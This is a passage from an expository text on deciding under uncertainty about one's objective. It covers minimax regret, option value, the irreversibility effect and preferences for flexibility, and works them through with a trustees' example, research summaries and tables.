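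The shortcut does work for some problems. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows how to break regret down into losses at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that working backwards through these losses gives the exact answer when the uncertainties are independent. Uncertainties about an objective are rarely independent, since a founder who meant A this year also meant A last year.

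### Asking questions to shrink the set

Regan and Boutilier wanted a robust policy partly to help decide what to ask the user. Their questions take the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds on the reward, so either answer halves the interval. For each state and action, they multiply the width of the reward's interval by how often the current policy, or the opponent's rival policy, takes that action in that state, and they ask about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever takes that action in that state, the answer cannot reduce the regret.

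They tested this on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The program drew a true reward function at random and used it to answer the questions. On average, the largest possible regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was near-optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took further answers.

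Here too, a good decision required knowing only a fraction of the utility function, since the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width at the end. Always asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly.

A more realistic test, with 900 combinations of state and action, involved allocating computing resources between two servers as demand changed. After 200 questions the largest possible regret was almost zero, and the program had asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin to choose the policies and the questions, the program asked about 68 per cent of the combinations and did worse. Its questions were less informative, so except at the very start it had a lower worst-case value, even though maximin is meant to maximise that value.

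These simulated users always answered correctly. Real people might confuse an immediate reward with its long-term consequences, a problem that Regan and Boutilier mention but leave out of their model. This matters especially for general resources. Someone asked how good it is to have £1,000 in the bank may think of what the money could buy. A program that records their answer as a reward for holding money, and adds another reward when the money is spent, will count the same benefit twice and save more than its user's objective justifies.

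Later work made the regret calculation faster by first finding every policy that is optimal for some reward function in R. Oh and Kim start with one such policy and work out the region of reward functions for which it remains optimal. This region has flat sides, so they step across each side to find a neighbouring policy, and repeat until no new policies appear. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which is a large improvement on earlier methods. However, that number can be very large.

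The minimax regret policy is always a random mixture of these specialised policies. A policy that is not optimal under any reward function in R, such as holding money that the trustees will never learn how to use, need not be in the mixture.

### When one policy can suit every case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to train artificial agents. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In one test, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner will therefore do nearly as well in training as one that looks for cheese.

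Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 1,000, and every score lies between 0 and 1. Always running to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of unusual mazes is no larger than the shortfall that training allows. But a policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret must score within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of the mazes. A policy that ignored the cheese would miss that mark if an opponent showed it only the unusual mazes.

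In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that searched for mazes with high regret all worked when that share was 1 per cent. The most advanced of them, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible score in each, worked at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. But in a harder task with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score.

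The designers here know the correct goal and can reward it even in the rare mazes, so the uncertainty is about which goal the agent will learn. Unlike the trustees, the mouse can also see which case it is in, so a single policy can do well in every maze.

When some regret is unavoidable, the rule can also stop improving a policy too early. Suppose every policy has a regret of at least 5 under some objective. A policy with a regret of 5 under every objective then ties with one that has a regret of 5 under a single objective and none under the others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall in this way because the opponent keeps choosing cases where the agent cannot improve. The paper's refinement keeps the worst-case guarantee but continues to improve the policy in other cases.

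### Preparing several policies

An agent that will learn which model is correct before it has to act does not need one policy that suits every model. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rescue team that can rehearse only a few plans and will choose one after inspecting the disaster area. The team prepares k policies, and its regret under each possible model is that of the best policy in the set. If the trustees were certain to learn the founder's purpose before the first payment, a single policy would have a regret of at least 5, while preparing both "always A" and "always B" would leave no regret.

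Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern on six kinds of test problem. Adding a second policy consistently reduced regret more than adding any later one, and on two of the problems it eliminated regret. In most of the problems the unknown was a fact about the surroundings, such as which routes were blocked, but in one it was the cost of labour and materials, which affects only the rewards.

Even finding the best single policy is NP-hard in this setting, where policies cannot randomise or use memory. The proof treats a policy as a list of answers to yes-or-no questions and each model as a condition on those answers. A policy with no regret then exists only if some list of answers meets every condition, and deciding whether such a list exists is a classic hard problem. The algorithm still found provably optimal pairs of policies within about 100 seconds on problems with up to 501 states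 or 100 models.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how regret falls as the set of policies grows. A device slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c works with probability 1 − (p − c)². Nine evenly spaced calibrations are available. Preparing only the calibration at 1/2 gives a largest regret of 1/4. Preparing three (0, 1/2 and 1) reduces this to 1/16, and preparing five reduces it to 1/64.

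These regret figures assume that the agent always selects the best calibration in the set. In practice, it would have to try several and learn from the results, and the figures don't include the losses from doing so. Each success or failure is evidence about the slip, but the consequences of an action may provide no such evidence about which objective is correct.

Similar methods exist for unknown rewards. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) builds a set one policy at a time. At each step, it finds the reward function under which the current set does worst and adds a policy for it. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) prepares small sets of policies for several stakeholders before anyone has decided how to weigh their interests. But someone still has to choose a policy from the set. If the trustees never receive a letter, preparing two plans gets them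 no more than they could get by choosing a single policy at the start.

This also distinguishes flexibility from general resources. A rescue team with two rehearsed plans can adapt to what it finds, even if each plan is useless for anything else. If there are only a few serious possibilities, spending on a few specialised preparations may be worth more than spending the same amount on something moderately useful in all of them.

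### Leaving some choices open

In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) let the decision-maker choose again at every step while the correct model is still unknown. Their method recommends a set of actions in each state instead of a single one. The total loss must stay within a fixed limit under every model, whichever sequence of recommended actions the decision-maker picks. Checking each choice separately is not enough, because ten choices that each lose 0.01 can lose 0.1 together.

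The method starts with a policy that meets the limit and adds one action at a time, keeping each action only if a calculated bound on the total loss stays within the limit. Song and Marrero prove that finding a model that breaks the limit is NP-hard, even with only one recommended action in each state. As with the backwards shortcut, treating linked uncertainties as independent can be far too pessimistic. In one example where several rewards depend on the same unknown, this raises the calculated loss from 0.01 to about 0.21.

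Their main application is treatment for high blood pressure over ten years, with uncertainty about patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol. They set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days of full health. Of the 32.0 million American adults in the study population with more than one suitable treatment, 93.6 per cent could keep a choice of treatments within this limit. When recommendations relied on a single forecast, only 0.2 per cent of these adults had plans that met the limit across all forecasts.

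For 3.4 per cent of the adults, no plan could meet the limit. Most of them were at low risk of heart disease and stroke, so the best plan used few drugs under an optimistic forecast but much more intensive treatment under a pessimistic one. Much as with the trustees, no single plan was close enough to the best under every possibility.

The uncertainty in this study concerns facts, but the recommended sets also help when part of the objective is unspecified. Some patients want fewer drugs and others want fewer changes of treatment. Patients lost about one day of full health on average when the option with the fewest current drugs was always chosen from the recommended sets, compared with always choosing the healthiest option. Doctors can therefore draw up the plan without knowing a patient's preferences. This hedges against uncertain preferences with a known loss of health, and it works because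 many treatments are nearly equally good for health. If one treatment were much better than the rest, the set would contain only that treatment.

### Several attempts at an unknown objective

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that varied behaviour is a rational response to uncertainty about the reward. They focus mainly on language models, which after training often give very similar answers even to ambiguous requests. Their theory covers single responses rather than sequences of decisions.

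Instead of scoring one answer by its average reward, they draw n answers independently from the policy, score the best of them under each possible reward function, and then average these scores:

J(π) = E over reward functions R of [E over answers y₁, …, yₙ of max R(yᵢ)]

In one test, a small model had to produce integers. One reward function favoured answers whose integers were all odd or all even, matching the last number in the prompt, and the other gave exactly the opposite reward. The average reward was zero for every answer, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with the new method it learned to give both kinds of answer. In a mathematics test that rewarded four ranges of answer length, the model trained with the new method produced correct answers in all four with no loss of overall accuracy.

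They also trained a model on mathematics problems with eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the right answer. The model had no information about which judges were reliable. The new method handled bad judges better than either averaging all the judges' scores or using the lowest score, which is the maximin approach.

The trustees' credences show where the benefit comes from. Suppose a proposal scores 1 if it names the purpose the founder meant and 0 otherwise. With one proposal, the new objective is just the average, so the trustees should always name A and score 0.6. With two independent proposals, of which the better one counts, the best policy is to name A with probability 0.6 each time. This scores

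0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76

If only one proposal counted, the same random policy would score 0.52, which is worse than always naming A. Randomising helps only if someone can recognise the better proposal and discard the other. Even then, it helps only because the two proposals are drawn independently. If the trustees could coordinate them, they would name A in one and B in the other and score 1.

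## The value of keeping options open

A menu is the set of options from which an agent will choose later, such as the dishes at a restaurant where it has booked a table. Economists have long valued a menu by its best item under each possible objective, which is also how GX-Chen and colleagues score a set of answers. An agent that values menus this way may give something up to keep its options open, but only if it expects to learn something before it chooses.

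### Choosing now and choosing later

Suppose a diner is booking a table for tonight and is equally likely to be in the mood for steak or for salad.

| Dish | Utility in the mood for steak | Utility in the mood for salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Salad | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Fish | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the diner orders on arrival, when they know their mood, a restaurant that serves steak and salad is worth 9, the average of 10 and 8. A restaurant that serves only one is worth 6. If the diner has to order when booking, the restaurant with both dishes is also worth 6, because they must choose one dish and each averages 6.

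Someone who orders on arrival finds the best dish for each mood and then averages, which gives an average of maxima. Someone who orders in advance averages each dish over the moods and then picks the highest, which gives the maximum of an average. For a menu M, with probability pₛ for each possible taste s, the two values are

Average of maxima: Σₛ pₛ [max u(b, s)], with the maximum over every b in M

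Maximum of the average: max [Σₛ pₛu(b, s)], with the maximum over every b in M

The difference, here 9 − 6 = 3, is the value of learning one's taste before choosing. An agent that cannot learn just maximises its mean utility function, so two menus combined are worth no more to it than the better of the two.

Adding fish to a menu of steak and salad raises the menu's value from 6 to 7 for a diner who orders in advance. It adds nothing for a diner who orders on arrival, after learning their preferences, because fish is never the best dish. A diner who expects to learn therefore needs specialised options rather than a compromise. Money that an agent holds until it learns its preferences is not a compromise like the fish, because it can still buy either specialised dish.

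The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. A diner who knows their mood could always ignore it and order the dish with the highest average. The statistician I. J. Good published a general version of this argument in 1967. Let b* be the option with the highest expected utility before any news arrives. Whatever the news, the agent's new favourite is at least as good as b* by its new credences. Averaged over all the possible news, b* has the same expected utility as before. So choosing after the news is worth at least as much as choosing b* now, and worth more if some possible news would make the agent strictly prefer another option.

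Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that waiting for it does not change the options. It also assumes that the agent updates its credences correctly and keeps maximising expected utility, which an agent following a robust rule may not do.

### What a taste for larger menus reveals

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked in the opposite direction, from choices to uncertainty. Kreps considered a person who ranks menus drawn from a finite set of options, and imposed two main conditions. The first is that a menu must be at least as good as any part of it. The second, which *Closure operators* (2022) calls ordinal submodularity, is that if adding some items to a menu gains nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains that menu must gain nothing either. Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies both conditions ranks menus as if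 by averaging the value of each menu's best item over possible future tastes.

The theorem does not show that such a person has any particular tastes in mind, and a future taste need not be the correct objective. Alice, who wonders whether she must give her £20 to charity, may expect to care less about strangers next year without thinking that an improvement. Averaging the maxima makes sense for her only if she expects her later view to be better informed. The sum also adds utilities from different tastes, which requires a common scale that different objectives often lack.

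Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that Kreps's theorem does not even determine which tastes the person expects to have. Suppose a diner prefers longer menus, whatever is on them. Each half of the table below gives three equally likely tastes that would explain this preference.

| Dish | First explanation | Second explanation |
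|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Pie | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Curry | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

If a menu's value is the sum of the highest scores its dishes receive under each taste, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both explanations rank menus by length, even though they have no tastes in common.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus contain lotteries. Take a menu with two items, soup and a coin toss between pie and curry, and add a third, a coin toss between soup and pie. Under the first explanation, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new item. Under the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because a diner who ranks pie first, soup next and curry last would choose the new coin toss. We can therefore tell which explanation is right by whether the diner would pay to add it.

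Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of a person's possible future tastes is essentially unique if each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. They need only mild conditions on how the person ranks menus, mainly that being free to randomise among a menu's items makes the menu neither better nor worse. They can then compare people, since someone who is more uncertain about the future, in their sense, must have a larger set of possible tastes.

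Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in an agent that knows its picture of the world is incomplete. Such an agent cannot list everything that might happen, but it can behave as if it had a list of the ways it might come to rank its options. This resembles the ordinary argument for saving money, which is that you don't know what you will need it for. They leave open whether a person who behaves this way really foresees those possibilities.

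The uniqueness result does not identify how probable each taste is, because a low probability affects the ranking of menus in the same way as a small unit of utility. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, separates the two by letting the ranking depend on outside information. Suppose hot weather makes a diner more likely to want salad but does not change how much a salad is worth to someone who wants one. If a forecast of heat makes the diner willing to pay more to have salad on the menu, the increase must come from the change in probabilities.

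A person's later choices can also help separate how likely they think each future taste is from how strong it would be. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, show that a person's ranking of menus and their later choices from those menus together determine these probabilities uniquely, if the person predicts the choices correctly. Someone who pays extra to have salad on the menu as well as steak, but orders steak every time, was probably wrong to expect to want salad.

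Dean and McNeill (2014) tested this model in the laboratory in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. Their subjects first ranked menus of contracts for doing a tedious job, then chose how much effort to put in under those contracts. 48 per cent of subjects strictly preferred flexibility, and the rest did not, even though the menus concerned their own future willingness to work. Ahn and Sarver's model described the relation between the rankings and the effort choices well.

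People may also want fewer options. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no desserts, and a negotiator may gain from being unable to make concessions. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by giving negative weight to future tastes that the agent would rather not satisfy. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) also weakens Kreps's first condition and specifies which kind of flexibility a decision-maker must find valuable.

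### The same choices can come from pessimism

A taste for larger menus need not come from averaging. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that whenever a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, its value can take the form

V(M) = min over s of [max u(b, s)], with the maximum over every b in M

This agent also learns its taste before choosing from a menu, but it values the menu as if it were sure to have the taste that the menu satisfies least. Gorno and Natenzon describe this as an extreme form of pessimism.

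A construction shows why this works for a finite set of options. It starts with any numbers V that represent the ranking of menus. For each menu N, it defines a taste under which every item on N is worth V(N) and every other item is worth as much as the menu of all options. Under the taste defined for M, menu M is worth exactly V(M). Under the taste defined for a longer menu that contains M, it is worth at least that much. Under any other taste, M includes an item with the highest possible value. The worst case for M is therefore V(M). These tastes are artificial, but someone who observes only the ranking of menus cannot rule them out.

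So any choices that fit an average of maxima also fit extreme pessimism, but the reverse is not true. Suppose trustees are sure to learn the founder's purpose before they act, and they value a menu by its worst case. The power to fund A is worth nothing to them if they can't also fund B, because the founder may have meant B. If they can already fund B, it is worth 10. This violates Kreps's second condition, which an averaging agent always satisfies, so choices like these would distinguish a pessimist from an averaging agent.

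### How likely the letter has to be

The trustees' money is a menu with two useful items, a gift to A and a gift to B. If a letter were certain to come and waiting cost nothing, holding the money would be worth 10. Giving it all to A now is worth 6, so the value of learning would be 4. In fact the letter comes only with probability q and waiting costs a fifth of the value, so holding is worth

0.8 × (6 + 4q) = 4.8 + 3.2q

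This is more than 6 when q is above 0.375.

Now let p be the trustees' credence in A, with p at least one half. If they hold the money, follow the letter if it comes and otherwise give everything to A, the expected value is 8p + 8q(1 − p). Committing to A now is worth 10p. Holding is therefore better when 8q(1 − p) is more than 2p, or

q > p / (4(1 − p))

The letter helps only if the founder meant B, which has probability 1 − p. If the founder meant A, waiting is a pure loss, because the money would have gone to the right place anyway. As p rises, the loss becomes more likely and the gain less likely, so the threshold rises quickly.

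| Credence in A | Chance of a letter above which holding is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | None: holding only ties if the letter is certain |

Once p reaches 0.8, waiting is no better than acting at once, however likely the letter is. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of its objective should act at once if waiting loses a fifth of the value, even though it may be wrong.

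The threshold depends heavily on the cost of waiting. If that cost is only 5 per cent, trustees with credence 0.6 should hold the money whenever the chance of a letter is above 8 per cent. So a delay that costs little can be worthwhile even when the trustees are unlikely to learn anything.

News also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. Suppose a letter is certain to come but names the right purpose only 55 per cent of the time. Trustees with credence 0.6 in A would still favour A after reading a letter that named B, so the letter would be worthless to them. It has value only if it is more than 60 per cent reliable, and it must be more than 75 per cent reliable to justify losing a fifth of the value.

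The threshold stays the same if the trustees can wait for several years, with the same chance of a letter and the same proportional loss each year. They learn nothing about the founder from a year without a letter, so if it was worth waiting last year, it is worth waiting again. With an even chance of a letter each year, the value of holding rises from 6.4 to about 6.67.

Diminishing returns make waiting less attractive, because splitting the fund now already protects the trustees against much of the damage from being wrong, so a letter would help them less. In the earlier case where a share x produces 10√x, the best immediate split scores 7.21. Holding the whole fund scores 8 with a letter and 5.77 without one, so waiting is better only if the chance of a letter is above about 65 per cent.

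Trustees who follow maximin need no credence in A or B. Holding the money and splitting it if no letter comes guarantees 4 + 4q. Splitting it evenly now guarantees 5, so they should hold when q is above 0.25. By the minimax theorem, an averaging agent with p = 0.5 has the same threshold, because the worst-case weights for the two purposes are one half each. The maximin trustees will wait at lower values of q than trustees with credence 0.6, because they act as if the purposes were equally likely.

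These calculations don't depend on the fact that money can buy thousands of other things. If the deed allowed the fund to go only to A or B, holding the fund would be worth just as much. An extra option adds to a menu's value only if the agent might come to think it best.

### The irreversibility effect

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, applied this reasoning to decisions such as whether to build a dam in a wild valley. A standard cost-benefit analysis recommends building if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that following this rule can be a mistake when the project is irreversible and its value will become clearer later.

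When the choice is all-or-nothing, the argument follows almost directly from Good's theorem. Once the government builds the dam, it has nothing left to decide, so news about the valley has no value to it. If it preserves the valley, the news may help it decide whether to build later, and at worst has no value. The prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for preservation but never weaken it. This is the irreversibility effect, in which an agent that expects better information before a later choice takes a less irreversible position today. The government may still do best to build now if the benefits of doing so are large enough.

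Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested whether people behave this way. Student subjects first chose a portfolio, which determined how much flexibility they had in a later investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect before the second decision. Subjects who expected more information chose more flexible positions, as the theory predicts.

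Rauchs and Willinger regard this as strong support for Henry's result. In a companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), they add that the effect is compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility. The result is therefore better evidence that people move in the right direction than that they calculate an average of maxima. The students were also uncertain about the investments, not about what they wanted from the money.

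### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two easily confused quantities. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines both for a project that an agent can carry out now or later but cannot reverse.

Quasi-option value comes from the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann. It is the value of learning, given that the agent waits:

QOV = (value of waiting with learning) − (value of waiting without learning)

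The other quantity comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), in which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat a possible investment like a financial option. It is the gain from being able to wait and learn at all, compared with a choice between now and never:

DPOV = (best value when the agent may wait and learn) − (best value when it must choose now or never)

For trustees with credence 0.6 and an even chance of a letter, holding the money is worth 6.4. With no chance of a letter, it would be worth 4.8, so the quasi-option value is 1.6. If the trustees couldn't wait, their best option would be worth 6, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.4.

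If the chance of a letter falls to a quarter, holding is worth 5.6. The quasi-option value is still 0.8, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero because the trustees should now commit to A. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting, because the agent also has to count what it gives up by not acting.

Traeger illustrates quasi-option value with a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Carrying it out now has an expected net value of 1. Waiting one period multiplies both cost and payoff by a discount factor β, but lets the agent learn the payoff before deciding. If the agent learned nothing by waiting, the delayed project would be worth β. Because the agent learns the payoff and builds only if it is 4, waiting is worth ½ × 3β = 1.5β. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5β.

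If β is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and the project's present net value is 1, so the agent should wait. Comparing only the quasi-option value of 0.45 with 1 would wrongly favour building now, because it leaves out the 0.9 that a delayed project would be worth even without learning. If β is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent should build now even though the quasi-option value is positive, at 0.3.

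Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not, because only the Dixit–Pindyck value includes the gain or loss from delay itself. It is the better guide to whether to wait, since a positive value always means that waiting is best. Traeger observes that quasi-option value is more useful for explaining why, because it isolates the contribution of learning.

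### When better information favours less flexibility

The argument about the dam depends on new information being useless after the irreversible choice. In many decisions, both options leave some later choices open, and expected learning can then favour the option that leaves fewer. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial rather than all-or-nothing.

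The restaurant example shows that expecting to learn one's preferences can favour the less flexible option. Suppose one restaurant serves steak and salad, and another also serves fish, but choosing it reduces utility by 0.5 units. A diner who must order in advance prefers the longer menu (6.5 units against 6), while a diner who will know their mood when ordering prefers the shorter one (9 against 8.5). Learning is worth 3 units with the shorter menu and 2 with the longer one, because fish gives some protection against ordering the wrong dish. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the irreversibility effect does hold if the value of information increases with the degree of flexibility.

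In 1980, Larry Epstein published a widely used test for how better information affects the amount x that an agent keeps or invests in the first period. Let J(x, ξ) be the value of choosing well in the second period with credences ξ. The test depends on the slope of J with respect to x, which is how much an extra unit of x is worth later. If this slope is a convex function of the credences, better information raises the agent's choice of x or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is concave, better information lowers x or leaves it unchanged.

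This is because better information spreads out the agent's later credences without changing their average. Trustees who start at 0.6 will end at 1 or 0 if a letter comes, and stay at 0.6 if it does not. This spread raises the expected benefit of another unit of x if that benefit is a convex function of the credence, and lowers it if the function is concave.

For the trustees, x is the share they hold and ξ is their later credence in A. The held money will be worth 8x times the larger of ξ and 1 − ξ. The slope of this value in x is therefore a V-shaped function of ξ, lowest at one half. Because that function is convex, a better chance of a letter never leads the trustees to hold less.

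Epstein also described a case of ordinary saving where the irreversibility effect fails, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A person divides their wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, while savings from the second earn an uncertain one, which the person may or may not learn before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving more in the first period preserves more options, so we would expect someone who will learn the return to save more then.

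The prospect of learning raises first-period savings if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. This elasticity measures how willing people are to accept less consumption in one period in exchange for more in another.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the person has £100. First-period savings keep their value, and second-period savings are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter.

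| Utility from consuming c | Elasticity | Saved in first period without learning | Saved in first period with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 2 | £71.93 | £73.77 |
| −1/c | 0.5 | £71.08 | £70.34 |

A person with a low elasticity wants fairly even consumption over time. Learning the return helps them use their later wealth better, so they need less of it and can spend more now. A person with a high elasticity spends less now, because they are willing to delay consumption to exploit a good return.

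Standard utility functions tie risk aversion to the elasticity, so Narain and colleagues used simulations to check whether risk aversion could be the real cause. When they varied the two separately, savings never fell with learning if the elasticity was above 1, however risk-averse the person was. They regard the exception as a special case that is probably unimportant in practice, and in the table above it is worth only 74 pence.

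But savings are a general resource, so this exception bears on whether expected learning is a reason to accumulate money. Uncertainty about the objective could have the same effect. If an agent expects to learn how best to spend its money, each pound it saves will do more good later, so an agent that wants steady achievement over time may save less.

It can also be hard to tell which choice is the flexible one. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machinery now and hires labour later, when it knows the price of its product. Expecting to learn the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if labour can easily replace it, and more if labour can't. Epstein took this as evidence against the irreversibility effect.

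Narain and colleagues reply that flexibility should mean the range of output the firm can produce. If workers can produce little without machines, owning more machines widens that range, so buying them is the flexible choice. This is a good defence of the effect, but it weakens the effect as an argument for holding money. A firm with cash and no machines may be unable to respond to a high price, while a firm that has sunk its cash in specialised equipment can.

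### When waiting is irreversible too

In the trustees' example so far, waiting has cost them part of the fund's value but left both purposes available. Waiting often closes options as well. Messina and Bosetti (2003) make this point about environmental policy, where regulation and conservation have sunk costs, just as development does. A government that postpones a dam may spend money it cannot recover on protecting the valley.

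Suppose purpose A is to save a building, and there is a probability r that its owner will demolish it while the trustees wait. If that happens, they can only give the money to B. With credence 0.6 in A and an even chance of a letter, holding the money is then worth

6.4(1 − r) + 3.2r = 6.4 − 3.2r

This is less than 6 if r is above one eighth, so a modest risk of losing the favourite purpose can reverse the decision, even though the money would remain just as flexible.

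Waiting may also produce no information. In the standard model, information arrives over time whatever the agent does. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, assumes instead that only an irreversible commitment can produce new information, and applies the model to the release of genetically modified organisms. The irreversibility effect can then disappear for some sizes of commitment. Uncertainty about one's own objective may often be like this. For example, someone who wonders whether they would value life as a musician is unlikely to find out by saving money.

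A small commitment may be enough to gain useful information. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) study cases where the probability of receiving information depends on how much development takes place. They call the resulting benefit of development its testing value. Testing value often favours partial development, so if information may also arrive without any development, it can lead a decision-maker to preserve more than they otherwise would.

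Suppose no letter exists, but a gift of a tenth of the fund to A would prompt an old friend of the founder to come forward and settle the question. The gift has an expected value of 0.6, and the remaining nine tenths will later achieve 7.2 whichever purpose the founder meant. The total is 7.8, compared with 6 for giving everything to A now and 4.8 for holding everything and giving it to A later.

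## How robust rules can conflict with keeping options open

By Good's theorem, free information never makes a choice worse in expectation for an agent that maximises expected utility. But an agent that follows maximin may pay to avoid information, and one that follows minimax regret may switch from one option to another when a third is added, even though it doesn't choose the third. Both rules can therefore favour less flexibility.

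### Paying not to look

Suppose the trustees, who know only that the founder meant A or B, must choose between two projects. Project X's output depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, X produces 10 if the founder meant A and nothing if the founder meant B. On tails, the figures are reversed. Project Y produces 4 in every case.

| Choice | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B | Worst value |
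|---|---|---|---|
| X, before the toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X, after heads | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X, after tails | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y, at any time | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin trustees who choose before the toss take X, because it guarantees an expected 5 under either objective. If they see the coin first, they take Y however it lands. Seeing the coin first lowers their guarantee from 5 to 4, so they would give up as much as 1 to avoid seeing it.

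The result of the toss is no evidence about what the founder meant. It still hurts them because they were hedged only while both results were possible. Before the toss, the chance of heads protects them if the founder meant A, and the chance of tails protects them if the founder meant B. Once the coin lands, they lose one of these protections, so after heads they worry that the founder meant B, and after tails that the founder meant A. No single credence p in A would justify both worries, since X is worth 10p after heads and 10(1 − p) after tails, and at least one of these is 5 or more.

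Looking at the coin never lowers the expected value for trustees who average. With credence 0.6 in A, X is worth 6 after heads and 4 after tails, so they can do no better than take X either way, and looking doesn't raise their expected value. With credence 0.7, X is worth only 3 after tails, so they would switch to Y in that case, and looking raises their expected value from 5 to 5.5.

Looking and then taking Y is worse under both objectives than taking X without looking. Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory had the same form, and averaging at a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem here too.

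A similar problem arises when the columns stand for people. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets everything, their prospects are equal before the toss but their outcomes are unequal after it, so an egalitarian's verdict may depend on when they judge. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition and never selects an outcome that could be improved for everyone. Myerson interprets the linearity condition in terms of whether society assesses welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved.

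### Randomised policies need someone to carry them out

In the earlier example, trustees giving away a painting could guarantee an expected value of 5 by tossing a coin between museums A and B, while a third museum guaranteed only 3. But if the coin selects A, giving A the painting has a worst-case value of 0, so trustees who follow maximin would then rather give it to the third museum. If they can toss again, they would prefer that to giving the painting to either museum. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so they would never give the painting away.

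Any robust policy that randomises between objectives, including the mixtures of specialised policies that minimax regret often selects, keeps its guarantee only if the agent carries out the random result without reconsidering. A program that executes a fixed policy can do this, but a committee might reconsider. Dividing money evenly between A and B avoids the problem because it produces 5 under either objective without relying on chance.

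*Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) discusses an older version of this puzzle. An urn holds ten black and yellow balls in unknown proportions. An agent that dislikes unknown odds won't bet on either colour if it can instead take a lottery worth slightly less than an even chance of winning. Howard Raiffa objected that the agent could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives it an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Bade points out that this works only if the agent then places the bet the coin selects. The toss provides no information about the urn, so an agent that disliked betting on black beforehand has no new reason to like it afterwards.

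Bade also proves that if an agent can randomise freely and always carries out its plans, an expected utility maximiser could have made the same choices. The minimax theorem gave a similar result for maximin policies. An agent that can randomise freely must therefore sometimes abandon its plans to behave visibly differently from an expected utility maximiser.

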